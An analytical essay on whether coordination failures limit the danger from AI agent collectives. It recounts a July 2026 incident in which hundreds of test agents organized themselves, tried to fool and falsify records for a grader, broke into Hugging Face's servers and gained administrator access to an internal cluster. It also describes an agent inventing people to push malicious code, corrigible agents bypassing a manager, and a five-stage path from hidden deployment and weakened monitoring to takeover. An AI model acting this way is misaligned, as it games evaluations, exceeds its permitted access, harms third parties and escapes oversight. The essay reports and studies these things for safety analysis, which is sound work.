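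How easily misalignment spreads isn't clear. Anderson thinks it spread among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but can't say how strongly. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues found the risk of spread between agents easy to reduce at present, although that may be because researchers have trouble inventing ideas that would catch on in a real group. Weckbecker and colleagues studied a form of spread that relies on subliminal associations in text, which would be much harder to filter out.

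The threshold varied widely in the letter-naming game. After a group had settled on one letter, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other. In one case, it took only 2% of the group to convert everyone else, while in another it took 67%. The number depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with, so there is no general figure for how many bad agents a group can tolerate.

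Caution can also spread between agents. The Bau Lab (2026) describes an agent called Doug that noticed a recurring attempt at manipulation and warned another agent, Mira. The two agreed on a more careful policy without being told to.

Anderson also expects groups that form spontaneously to have more ambitious goals than most single agents, because agents with ambitious goals are more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. Groups with persistent goals are also more likely to survive when an operator disrupts them. These ideas are mostly speculation so far, and Anderson calls the evidence from the Hugging Face attack mixed.

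### Safe agents in an unsafe organization

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organizations of agents with assigned roles. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations behaved worse than the single agents, even though agents in a team might be expected to catch each other's lapses.

Ten of the twelve tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which US agencies had penalized companies. One of these was to plan how a regional bank could increase its market presence and profit, which the lender Countrywide Financial had once done by discriminating between borrowers. The other two tasks were to program a news recommender, using data in which fake stories attracted more views, and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

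The organizations did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting jobs, ethics meant keeping to principles that Anthropic has published for Claude, and the organizations' proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from organizations also rated those proposals less ethical, at an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

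Part of the explanation is the division of labour that makes orchestration useful. When a manager split up a job, the other agents tended to overlook concerns that it didn't write into the subtasks. An agent that only had to make financial projections didn't check whether the plan was fair, while a single agent given the whole job always considered the ethics.

The rest looks like the coordination failures in *CooperBench*. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and later stopped writing to those agents. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that would maximize misinformation. The agent reviewing it had written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. The organizations had managers and roles, so having an orchestrator didn't prevent this kind of failure. Poor communication made the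 outcome more harmful.

Newer models may not have the same problem. With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores (on a 0-to-1 scale) fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting jobs and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. Training individual models better can therefore make their organizations safer, but a developer can't assume this without testing the organization.

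A mathematical result also supports this reply. Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that corrigible agents can form a group that isn't corrigible.

In their example, a manager supervises two agents that each control an advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign without asking, scrap it, or ask the manager. The manager knows what the campaigns are worth but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose money. The table gives the first agent's expected profit.

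| First agent's choice | Second agent scraps | Second agent asks | Second agent launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Ask | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Scrap | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

If the second campaign is certain not to run, the first agent prefers to ask, because the manager might stop a bad campaign. The agent is therefore corrigible on its own. But if the second campaign might run, asking lets the manager run only that one, and the first agent expects that outcome to lose money. So it launches without asking. The second agent's best response is to launch as well, and the manager loses control of both campaigns, though each agent would have deferred alone.

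This can't happen if the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values. In that case, corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, however many there are. Agrawal and colleagues found that the guarantee fails for many other ways of combining the values.

The proof shows that the problem can occur but doesn't show how common it is. The margins in the example are small, since asking beats launching by only 0.01 when the agent is alone. The model also assumes that the agents can't communicate and can bypass the manager. If they could talk, they might agree to wait, so better coordination could restore human control here.

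### Harm without a common aim

Most of the harms in these experiments are limited, and people could reverse many of them. An administrator can clear a jammed queue, and a regulator can investigate high prices. Larger versions might be much worse, for instance if the shared resource were a hospital's wireless network instead of a job queue. But the agents still wouldn't be trying to cause the damage, so they wouldn't look for another way to cause it if somebody blocked their requests. Taking over a country would require a group to keep pursuing its goal while people tried to stop it. Anderson accepts that correlated failures are less risky than agents that scheme together.

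This distinction is less clear when the agents themselves have goals. Each agent in the programming feud found ways around the others' resistance without any help. If a thousand copies of a model acquired the same harmful goal at the same moment, each could pursue it despite resistance without messaging the others. Anderson gives the example of a sudden takeover attempt by all the agents working in an AI company's shared code.

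But copies that think alike also tend to choose the same job. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the group does best if everyone cooperates, but each player can gain by betraying the others. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores. Thinking alike can make a thousand agents attack at once, but they would still need an orchestrator or some way of organizing themselves for some to break in while others move money or keep watch.

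## What happened when OpenAI's agents organized themselves

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart formed a group with leaders, specialists and rules, and broke into another company's computers. The incident is the best available evidence on whether agents can now organize themselves without being assigned roles.

The most detailed account comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices going through the agents' messages and recorded reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

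### Thousands of agents taking the same test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to get a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone and without open access to the internet. Some had large enough budgets to run for days.

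Many of the agents had no chance of succeeding. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the tasks, the specified flaw can't yield the flag. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents that met there were therefore mostly stuck, and for similar reasons.

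The agents could communicate because they all installed software from one shared service. It didn't keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could notice others using it and leave them messages. Agents in training had been doing this since 12 May, when one left a note asking for a missing file. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the service. Engineers erased the messages when they rebuilt it, but the leaders handling the outage didn't realize that agents had been using the service to communicate. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were leaving each other messages again.

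### From a request for help to a break-in

The main message board began with an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had worked out that its task was impossible, and on the evening of 8 July it posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe the grader would check a record of their actions to see how they had got the flag. From then on, the group spent much of its effort trying to find a way to deceive the grader.

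About ten hours after the board began, another agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder decided to hand over its work and sent the new agent a file of notes. The new agent used the notes to skip checks the founder had already made, then divided the problem into several lines of research and began assigning them to other agents.

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this research. The founder had seen a private dataset there that might contain useful records of earlier tests, and asked whether anyone had login details. On 10 July, an agent found working login details that people had accidentally exposed online, and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data. Another agent did the same and shared its method, and hundreds of agents stopped what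 they were doing to join in.

That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, the group went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several parts of it in less than 13 hours. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

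At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect something outside the group shut them down. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

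Some agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster in OpenAI's own systems. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company didn't learn of the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

### How the agents divided the work

The successor became the most important organizer in the first few days. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself, and then sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took charge of the attack.

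Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even 17% would be a lot of influence for an agent that nobody had put in charge.

During the attack, agents specialized in what they called "lanes". Some looked for weaknesses, while others searched for login details or handled communication. JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, assigned agents to lanes, but many agents chose their own. The investigators had an AI classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

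| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting login details or infrastructure for the group | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

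The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to get something useful from the attack, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. In that case, the organizers were mostly directing agents that already wanted to take part.

The group also developed customs that no organizer had planned. The board's list of messages grew too long to use comfortably. On 9 July, one agent announced a personal mailbox, but no one ever wrote to it. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time it slowly caught on. One agent that copied the idea after seeing another's mailbox eventually had 124 items in its own. By 13 July, mailboxes held about 19,500 messages.

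These agents had two advantages over the pairs in *CooperBench*. They usually understood each other at once, even in messages so compressed that outsiders could hardly read them, probably because they were copies of the same model working on similar problems. They could also check each other's claims. They shared more than 5,000 files, and when one agent announced a discovery, others could often run its code to see whether it worked.

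### Rules for holding back and going ahead

The agents on the board used a small set of signals to avoid interfering with each other as they shared tools. HOLD meant others should wait, VETO blocked a proposal, and GO approved one. They also used "owner" for the agent responsible for a particular job.

Wijk and colleagues describe a case where these rules worked well. One team depended on a shared file that only its owner was supposed to replace. The file disappeared, and the owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that an agent in a similar situation had waited before stepping in, so it announced a countdown and restored the file when no one objected. When the owner came back, it thanked the agent for taking over.

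These agents coordinated much better than the ones in Anthropic's programming feud, which locked each other out of a shared machine. This may be partly because the agents in the feud had incompatible instructions, while these had the shared goal of getting the same file in the same place.

The rules could also restrain the group. One agent got into an email account and considered using it to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It put the idea to the board, and another agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent obeyed, even though both were breaking into a company at the time.

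But the same rules could also lead an agent to resume an action it had stopped. OpenAI describes an agent that had stopped because it was about to do unauthorized damage to Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission and continued, although neither agent had the authority to approve the action.

Anyone could post under any name, which made such messages even riskier. On 13 July, an agent mistook another agent's name for its own and accidentally set off an action under it. Some agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically, so that an impostor couldn't fake them without the signer's secret key. Nineteen agents published public keys within about two and a half hours, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. Agents that found the board later adopted the practice too.

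The signatures could show that a message came from the same sender as earlier ones, but not that the sender was right or had a good reason to give orders. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's research required an agent to give up its own chance of passing. For example, one question was what the grader did after an agent submitted its answer. An agent stops running when it submits, so it can't see this itself, but it can arrange for information to reach the others afterward, at the risk of disrupting the grading of its own work.

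The successor appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. After many failed attempts, one volunteer got a small detail about the grader back to the board, with technical help from about half a dozen other agents. A lone agent, however capable, couldn't have run this experiment, because another agent had to be there to receive the result.

Recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. One agent promised to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to delay for two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its promise, saying the results could save hundreds of others. The agent eventually agreed. In another case, a coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

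The obstacle economists expect in a human revolt, that people wait for others to take the risks, was therefore fairly weak here. But many volunteers had less to lose than it seems, because they had already seen the flag the group had worked out and believed the grader would fail them for it. One volunteer with a very large budget left concluded that its prospects were probably close to zero anyway, so a sacrifice was rational.

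The agent that first proposed these experiments on the grader prepared to run one itself, but decided that the risk to its own task was too high and removed its preparations minutes before submitting. The incident shows that some agents will make large sacrifices for a group when they think they have already failed, but it is weaker evidence about agents that expect to succeed.

### Where coordination failed

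The group wasted effort in many of the ways one would expect from smaller experiments. The successor complained early on of "too many duplicate efforts". It tried to fix this by assigning work, but agents kept solving the same problems separately. At least three found ways to falsify entries in the records of their actions before the group adopted a method from a fourth. The investigators aren't sure why the earlier methods didn't spread. One of those agents stopped running 22 seconds after it succeeded, probably because it had crashed its own system. The others don't seem to have shared easy-to-use code, whereas the fourth agent did.

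The veto rule worked only if other agents had time to read a proposal. In one case, an agent announced a risky plan and said it would proceed unless someone objected, but it allowed only about 40 seconds. No one responded, and the agent treated the silence as consent.

Agents also ignored HOLD messages. One agent returned to a shared program and found that another had overwritten it despite a HOLD, so the next job would run the wrong code. OpenAI quotes a complaint about agents that had ignored requests to pause while their automatic updates, sent every few minutes, were blocking another team's work.

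Some experiments destroyed the agents that ran them. Agents' computers occasionally restarted and returned to an earlier state, and the group wanted to know how to trigger this. On 9 July, one agent urged another to try a method that might crash it permanently. The second agent volunteered, announced the test, and never reported back. That evening, an agent told the others to stop a different experiment after several volunteers had gone silent. Wijk and colleagues found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before this warning, more than in any other five-minute period for hours before or after.

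The group did learn from some of its mistakes. After the first volunteer disappeared, agents posted warnings within about ten minutes, and others became much more careful. Agents suspected for a while that memory shortages caused the restarts, but they dropped the theory when others reported restarts without any shortage. When one agent confidently predicted the wrong time for the next wave of restarts, others quickly pointed out the error. The agents in the AI Village, who spent many hours on a contact list that didn't exist, were much slower to correct each other.

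### Days of work on an imaginary problem

The group's largest mistake was assuming that OpenAI's version of the test worked as the paper described. OpenAI's grader didn't check how an agent had got its flag, so an agent could have submitted the flag that the group had worked out on the first night and received full marks.

Nearly everything that followed, including the break-in, was therefore unnecessary. OpenAI notes that the agents did all of it "for no improvement on evaluation score". They also worked hard to falsify the records they thought the grader would read. About 7% of the agents whose records the investigators examined had some success, though only in small tests.

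A single careful agent might have made the same mistake, so this may not have been a failure of coordination. The paper did describe such a check, and an agent couldn't see its own score after submitting. The group sensibly tried to learn how the grader worked, but no agent questioned the assumption strongly enough to change the plan. Adding more agents increased how much work the group could do on the project, but apparently didn't improve its judgement about whether the project was worth doing.

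The attack also did little for the group's own aims. The successor assigned agents to check whether Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to break into. They found no link, and the successor seems to have stopped pursuing the idea. By 13 July, the group still hadn't found a general way to deceive the grader it imagined.

The attack was pointless, but that did not lessen the harm to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A group can have poor judgement about its goals and still be competent at the harmful steps it takes towards them.

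### How far to trust the account

The investigators conclude that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. To estimate this, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for another six.

The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They warn that these AI analysts often made mistakes and may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them.

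The agents tended to describe themselves as highly organized, with teams, owners, deadlines and phases. An analyst who took them at their word would overestimate how organized they were. The most reliable findings don't depend on these descriptions, and include the number of messages, the signatures, the files that agents shared, and how quickly hundreds of agents moved to the same target. The percentages of assignments and the agents' reasons for joining are less certain.

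The two published accounts also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR, the research organization where two of the investigators work, and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents already had the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to trick the grader. The investigators' analysis suggests that learning to trick the grader was the primary motive for about 60% of the agents that joined at the peak, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or earlier agents' records. Either way, the agents shared an interest in what Hugging Face held.

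### What the incident means for each position

The argument that coordination failures limit the danger from AI collectives assumes that current agents can't divide work, share knowledge and reach decisions unless someone imposes a structure on them. That is no longer tenable as a general claim, because hundreds of these agents did all three even though OpenAI gave them no manager, roles or task list.

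The test did supply some structure, as a defender of the argument could point out, because it gave the agents a common problem and a place to write. But this is much less structure than the roles and schedules that researchers usually have in mind, and agents may find the same kind in any large organization where many of them work with the same tools.

A better defence is that coordination may not have added much. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much it helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Single agents made the two main breakthroughs in the attack, and there was no comparison with agents that couldn't communicate. The investigators still believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The experiments on the grader are a clear example. In the break-in itself, coordination probably helped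 the agents by letting them share login details and methods and work faster. Anderson argues that parallel work helps real attacks more than it helps laboratory searches for flaws, because attackers can do more before defenders respond.

Finding willing partners turned out to be easy, although the difficulty of conspiring in secret was the argument's strongest support. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part, but very few let such concerns stop them. The investigators searched all their records and found between three and six agents that thought about alerting a person, none of which did. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it.

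The incident provides less evidence about whether agents can keep secrets, because these agents hardly tried to. They reasoned openly about what they were doing and rarely mentioned hiding it from people. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' recorded reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. People had also seen warning signs. One OpenAI team noticed activity on the earlier message board in late May, and in June staff traced an alert to the agents but decided they didn't need to stop the test.

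The evidence supports the orchestrator reply reasonably well. An orchestrator emerged within the group and gave useful direction, so a group may not need one from outside. But most assignments came from other agents, and the group had no single leader whose removal would obviously have ended it. Activity fell sharply after the main coordinators disappeared, but many ordinary members disappeared at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators. On 13 July, another agent was already coordinating work and had helped introduce signed messages.

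The incident also fits the reply that more capable models will coordinate better, since these agents did far better than those in experiments with older models. But it can't show that greater intelligence was the cause, because OpenAI had specifically trained the main model for persistence and collaboration, and the agents had more time and better ways to check each other's work than the pairs in *CooperBench*.

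Correlated behaviour, which is central to the reply from uncoordinated harm, explains much of how the group formed. Copies of one model met the same obstacle and looked for a way around it in the same place. They had started a less popular message board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. No one had to persuade most members to adopt the group's goal. Anderson similarly argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that gathered there may have been unusually easy to influence.

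However, correlation had limits. Agents separately discovered how to falsify records, but this had little effect until one agent packaged its method for others. The agents' similarity gave them a common aim, and communication let them build on each other's results. Anderson also notes that the aim was modest, since the group was only trying to pass a test. Nothing in the incident shows that agents could organize as well around a goal that most of them didn't already have.

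### Unusual conditions

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Many agents had impossible tasks, they kept going for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their instructions. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can buy, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the board.

OpenAI had also switched off several safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ordinary customers made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym. These experiments were preliminary, run by OpenAI itself, and limited to this one test.

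These conditions explain the scale of the incident better than they explain the communication. Agents in training had left each other notes since May while working on unrelated tasks, including one that needed a protein database. When engineers erased the board in July, agents had a new one within about a day of the restart. They also found several other places to exchange messages and files. A shared place to write seems to be enough for agents like these to start communicating, but a large joint project may also need a common obstacle and a lot of time.

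The organization could also outlast its members. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. The later agents didn't need to contact the earlier ones or know their plans, because the results of their work were still there.

### Mythos 5 and the accounts left for others

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a smaller case from the same month. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

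In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI hasn't found any real-world harm from the actions.

One agent also left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It gave instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, an agent used a public place as a communication channel, and other agents recognized it as one.

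The conditions were similar too. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. AISI is still unsure to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real.

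The case makes it less likely that unauthorized collaboration is peculiar to OpenAI's training. It is much weaker evidence of self-organization, because one agent took most of the unsanctioned actions in a sustained effort, and passing on accounts requires far less coordination than the assignments, vetoes and specialized roles on OpenAI's message board.

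## How much coordination serious harm requires

The coordination-limit argument starts from the premise that some grave harms require many AI agents to act jointly (premise 1). Some do, but probably fewer than it seems, because a project can involve hundreds of agents without depending on all of them. How much coordination a project needs depends mainly on what happens to it when one agent fails.

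In a one-success task, the group succeeds as soon as any member does. If a hundred people search a field for a lost key, only one of them has to find it. In an all-parts task, the group succeeds only if every member does its part, as in a relay race, where one dropped baton loses the race for the whole team.

### The arithmetic of the two kinds of task

Suppose 700 agents, about the number that attacked Hugging Face, each look for a flaw in a company's software, and each has only a 0.5% chance of finding one. The chance that all fail is 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 3%, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time.

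If a job has 20 parts, each done by a different agent that is 95% reliable, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% reliability, it is about 82%. A large group of agents that each nearly always fail can therefore be almost certain to succeed at a search, while 20 agents that are each 95% reliable will usually fail at a joint job.

Both calculations assume that the agents succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model don't, and this changes the two results in opposite directions.

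Suppose the model can recognize the relevant kind of flaw at only half of all companies. Each agent has a 1% chance of finding it at those companies and no chance at the others. The average is still 0.5%, but the group now succeeds only about half the time, and adding more copies won't help.

For the joint job, suppose that every agent is certain to do its part in half of all jobs, because those jobs suit the model very well, and is 90% reliable in the other half. Each agent's average reliability is still 95%, but the chance that all 20 succeed rises from 36% to about 56%, because the failures are concentrated in fewer jobs. Similar agents are therefore worse at searching than the simple calculation implies, but better at jobs where every part must work.

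The calculations also assume a single attempt at each part. If two agents independently try each of the 20 parts, and only one has to succeed, the chance of finishing the job rises from 36% to about 95%. Backups help only if the group can tell which attempts succeeded and the failed ones do no damage. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem met both conditions, because a program rejected any proof that didn't work.

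Secrecy fails if any one agent gives it away, so adding agents makes it harder. If each of 700 conspirators has a 0.5% chance of alerting a person, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. The calculation is the same as for the search, but here having more agents helps the people they are trying to deceive.

Yet Gizmodo, citing the investigators' findings, reported that no agent raised the alarm during the attack on Hugging Face. Perhaps each agent's chance of reporting was much lower than 0.5%. But the agents were mostly copies of one model and had read the same messages, so the plan did not have 700 independent chances to fail. This similarity could also work against a conspiracy, since training that made one copy report the others would probably make many copies do so.

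### Searching together and building together

An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how one agent's discovery can spread through a group. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how the company set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematical problems. After 57 minutes, the group had correctly solved 37. Then one agent discovered how to trick the program that graded the answers, and the other 99 could copy the trick without having to find it themselves. It spread through a shared library and later through direct messages, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34 problems. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

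Searching for security flaws is a more practical example. In Anthropic's experiment where 45 agents shared a forum, the group needed about as many tokens to find each flaw as agents searching the same code separately.

The group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that many were left to find. It also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite using about four times as many tokens. In such a search, another agent is useful even if it coordinates badly, because it might find something the others missed.

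The skill of each agent seems to have mattered a great deal. A group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while a group arranged the same way but running on Opus 4.8 found 41.

This helps explain why agents that work well together at finding flaws can work badly together at writing software. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't undermine the others' work. A separate agent checked every reported flaw, so a false report did little damage. Anthropic points out that the parts of a large program depend on one another in ways that change as the program grows. A faulty part can break every part that relies on it.

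In *CooperBench*, a pair of agents passed only if both features worked after the researchers merged them. The pairs' failures are good evidence about harms that need many parts to work together, but weak evidence about harms that need only one lucky discovery.

Coordination can still improve a search. Anthropic expects groups of specialized agents to outperform uncoordinated searches in the future. Anderson adds that current models rarely connect findings from different fields on their own, even when they can follow the connection once someone points it out. If one agent asks another to check its section of a program for a particular kind of flaw, they may be able to combine several small flaws into one serious attack.

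Suppose a break-in takes five steps, and an agent has a 0.5% chance of solving any step in one try. An agent working alone, with one try at each step, completes all five about three times in a trillion. With 700 such agents, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 2 in a billion. But if all 700 try each step and whoever solves it shows the others how, they complete all five about 86% of the time.

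Real agents can retry a step, so the true gap would be much smaller. But the example shows how much a group can gain just by sharing what works on a message board, even if it never divides up the work or agrees on a plan.

### Break-ins, hidden deployments and seizures of power

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four things that AI agents might do without permission. Agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of the environments meant to contain them. The other two, full escape and infiltration from the inside, are still hypothetical but perhaps not far off.

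Comparing harms by how many things must go right at once helps in assessing the argument that coordination failures limit the danger from AI collectives. Most serious harms combine tasks that need many things to go right at once with tasks that need only a few.

| Harm | Where one success is enough | Where every part must work |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a company | Finding a flaw or a working password | Little, if the agents can retry |
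| Keeping a hidden deployment inside an AI company | Getting access and starting the first hidden agent | Escaping every monitor, day after day |
| Seizing power over a country | Getting into particular systems | Controlling many institutions while people resist |

Breaking into a company requires the least coordination, so evidence that agents organize themselves badly gives little reason to think this risk is low. Break-ins are also the harm people have the most experience handling. Sourbut estimates that cyberattacks cost trillions of dollars a year worldwide but considers the problem largely manageable because defenders keep finding and fixing flaws.

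A hidden deployment is a set of agents running on a company's computers without its permission or control. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) described the danger more than a year before the July incident. Agents that help develop AI could create malicious software that spreads through the company's systems, then run more and more copies on its servers. The agents might do this because of their own harmful goals or because a rogue employee told them to.

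One capable agent might be able to start such a deployment, but to keep it going, the agent must avoid discovery every day. If the company has a 1% chance of discovering the deployment on any given day, the deployment has about a 16% chance of lasting 180 days. If the daily chance of discovery is 0.1%, the deployment has about an 84% chance of lasting that long. A larger group of agents can do more in that time but also leaves more traces.

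Discovery matters less if a group of agents can re-form afterward, because the group doesn't have to escape notice every day. In an essay on the incident, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes three secret AI "civilizations" that arose at OpenAI over three months, each from the remains of the one before, until the third took over part of the company.

These groups had an unusual advantage, though, because the engineers who erased the message board in July didn't know that agents were using it. If they had known, they would presumably have looked for what the agents had left elsewhere. The third group gained administrator access to a research cluster, but that falls short of a deployment that stays hidden for months while it grows. So it is reasonable for Sourbut to list infiltration from the inside as hypothetical even after the incident.

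Seizing power fits premise 1 best. Agents would have to act in many places, often at the same time, against people trying to stop them, and a failure in one place could alert people everywhere else. But some of the worst harms need less coordination. Releasing a dangerous pathogen could kill a great many people, and it would take skill and materials but not hundreds of agents acting together.

### Cotra's path from a hidden deployment to power

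Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July incident, has described how a hidden deployment could lead to a seizure of power. In an essay of August 2026, which Platformer quotes, she argues that agents could take over an AI company first and use it to gain power elsewhere. The path has five stages:

1. Agents set up a hidden deployment inside the company.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that might expose it.
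3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group, and try to make sure those models serve the group's interests.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI agents, until the group controls how the company operates and how it develops future models.
5. By then governments and armed forces may depend fully on these models, so the group could seize power through them.

This path needs much less self-organization than an open AI revolt. In the fourth stage, the company gives the agents jobs, permissions and ways to communicate so they can do its work. This provides the organization that groups of agents find hard to build for themselves. The early stages also don't require hundreds of agents to act at once, since a small group could hide and wait for better models.

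Continuity is the main requirement that every part of the group must meet. The group has to stay hidden, and each new generation of models has to accept its aims or at least not expose them, because a single generation that reported the group could end the plan.

Cotra wrote that the July incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the publicly known cases of six months earlier, in which single agents cheated by editing tests or reading answer files. She expected the leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden deployment of this kind within six months, by about the end of February 2027. Her forecast is that agents will be able to carry out this first stage, not that they will do it or that a takeover will happen by then.

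The 50% figure is hard to interpret because it assumes that the remaining distance is similar in kind to the distance already covered. Going from one agent editing a test to 700 agents attacking a company was a large step in scale and cooperation. The remaining steps depend more on patience, secrecy and a desire for power, and the July agents showed little of any of these.

Cotra accepts that those agents weren't trying hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term, but she thinks they could easily have done both if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of an automatic grader. This is persuasive for deception, because the agents' methods for falsifying their records would also have affected the records that people read. It is less persuasive for long-term planning, because an agent that only wants to pass a test has no obvious reason to keep a hidden deployment going after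 the test ends.

Some critics object to treating such incidents as signs of rebellion. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On this view, the agents followed a broad instruction in a badly designed environment, much as machine-learning systems have long found unintended shortcuts to high scores. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, calls the explanation for agent swarms "relatively mundane" and cautions against treating agents' written reasoning as good evidence of real goals.

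These objections are strongest against the later stages of Cotra's path, where the agents would need aims that nobody gave them. In the earlier stages, an agent could set up a hidden deployment because it expects extra computing power to help with an assigned task, just as the July agents broke into a company that their task didn't mention. The same *Scientific American* article notes that agents can cause damage without an independent agenda.

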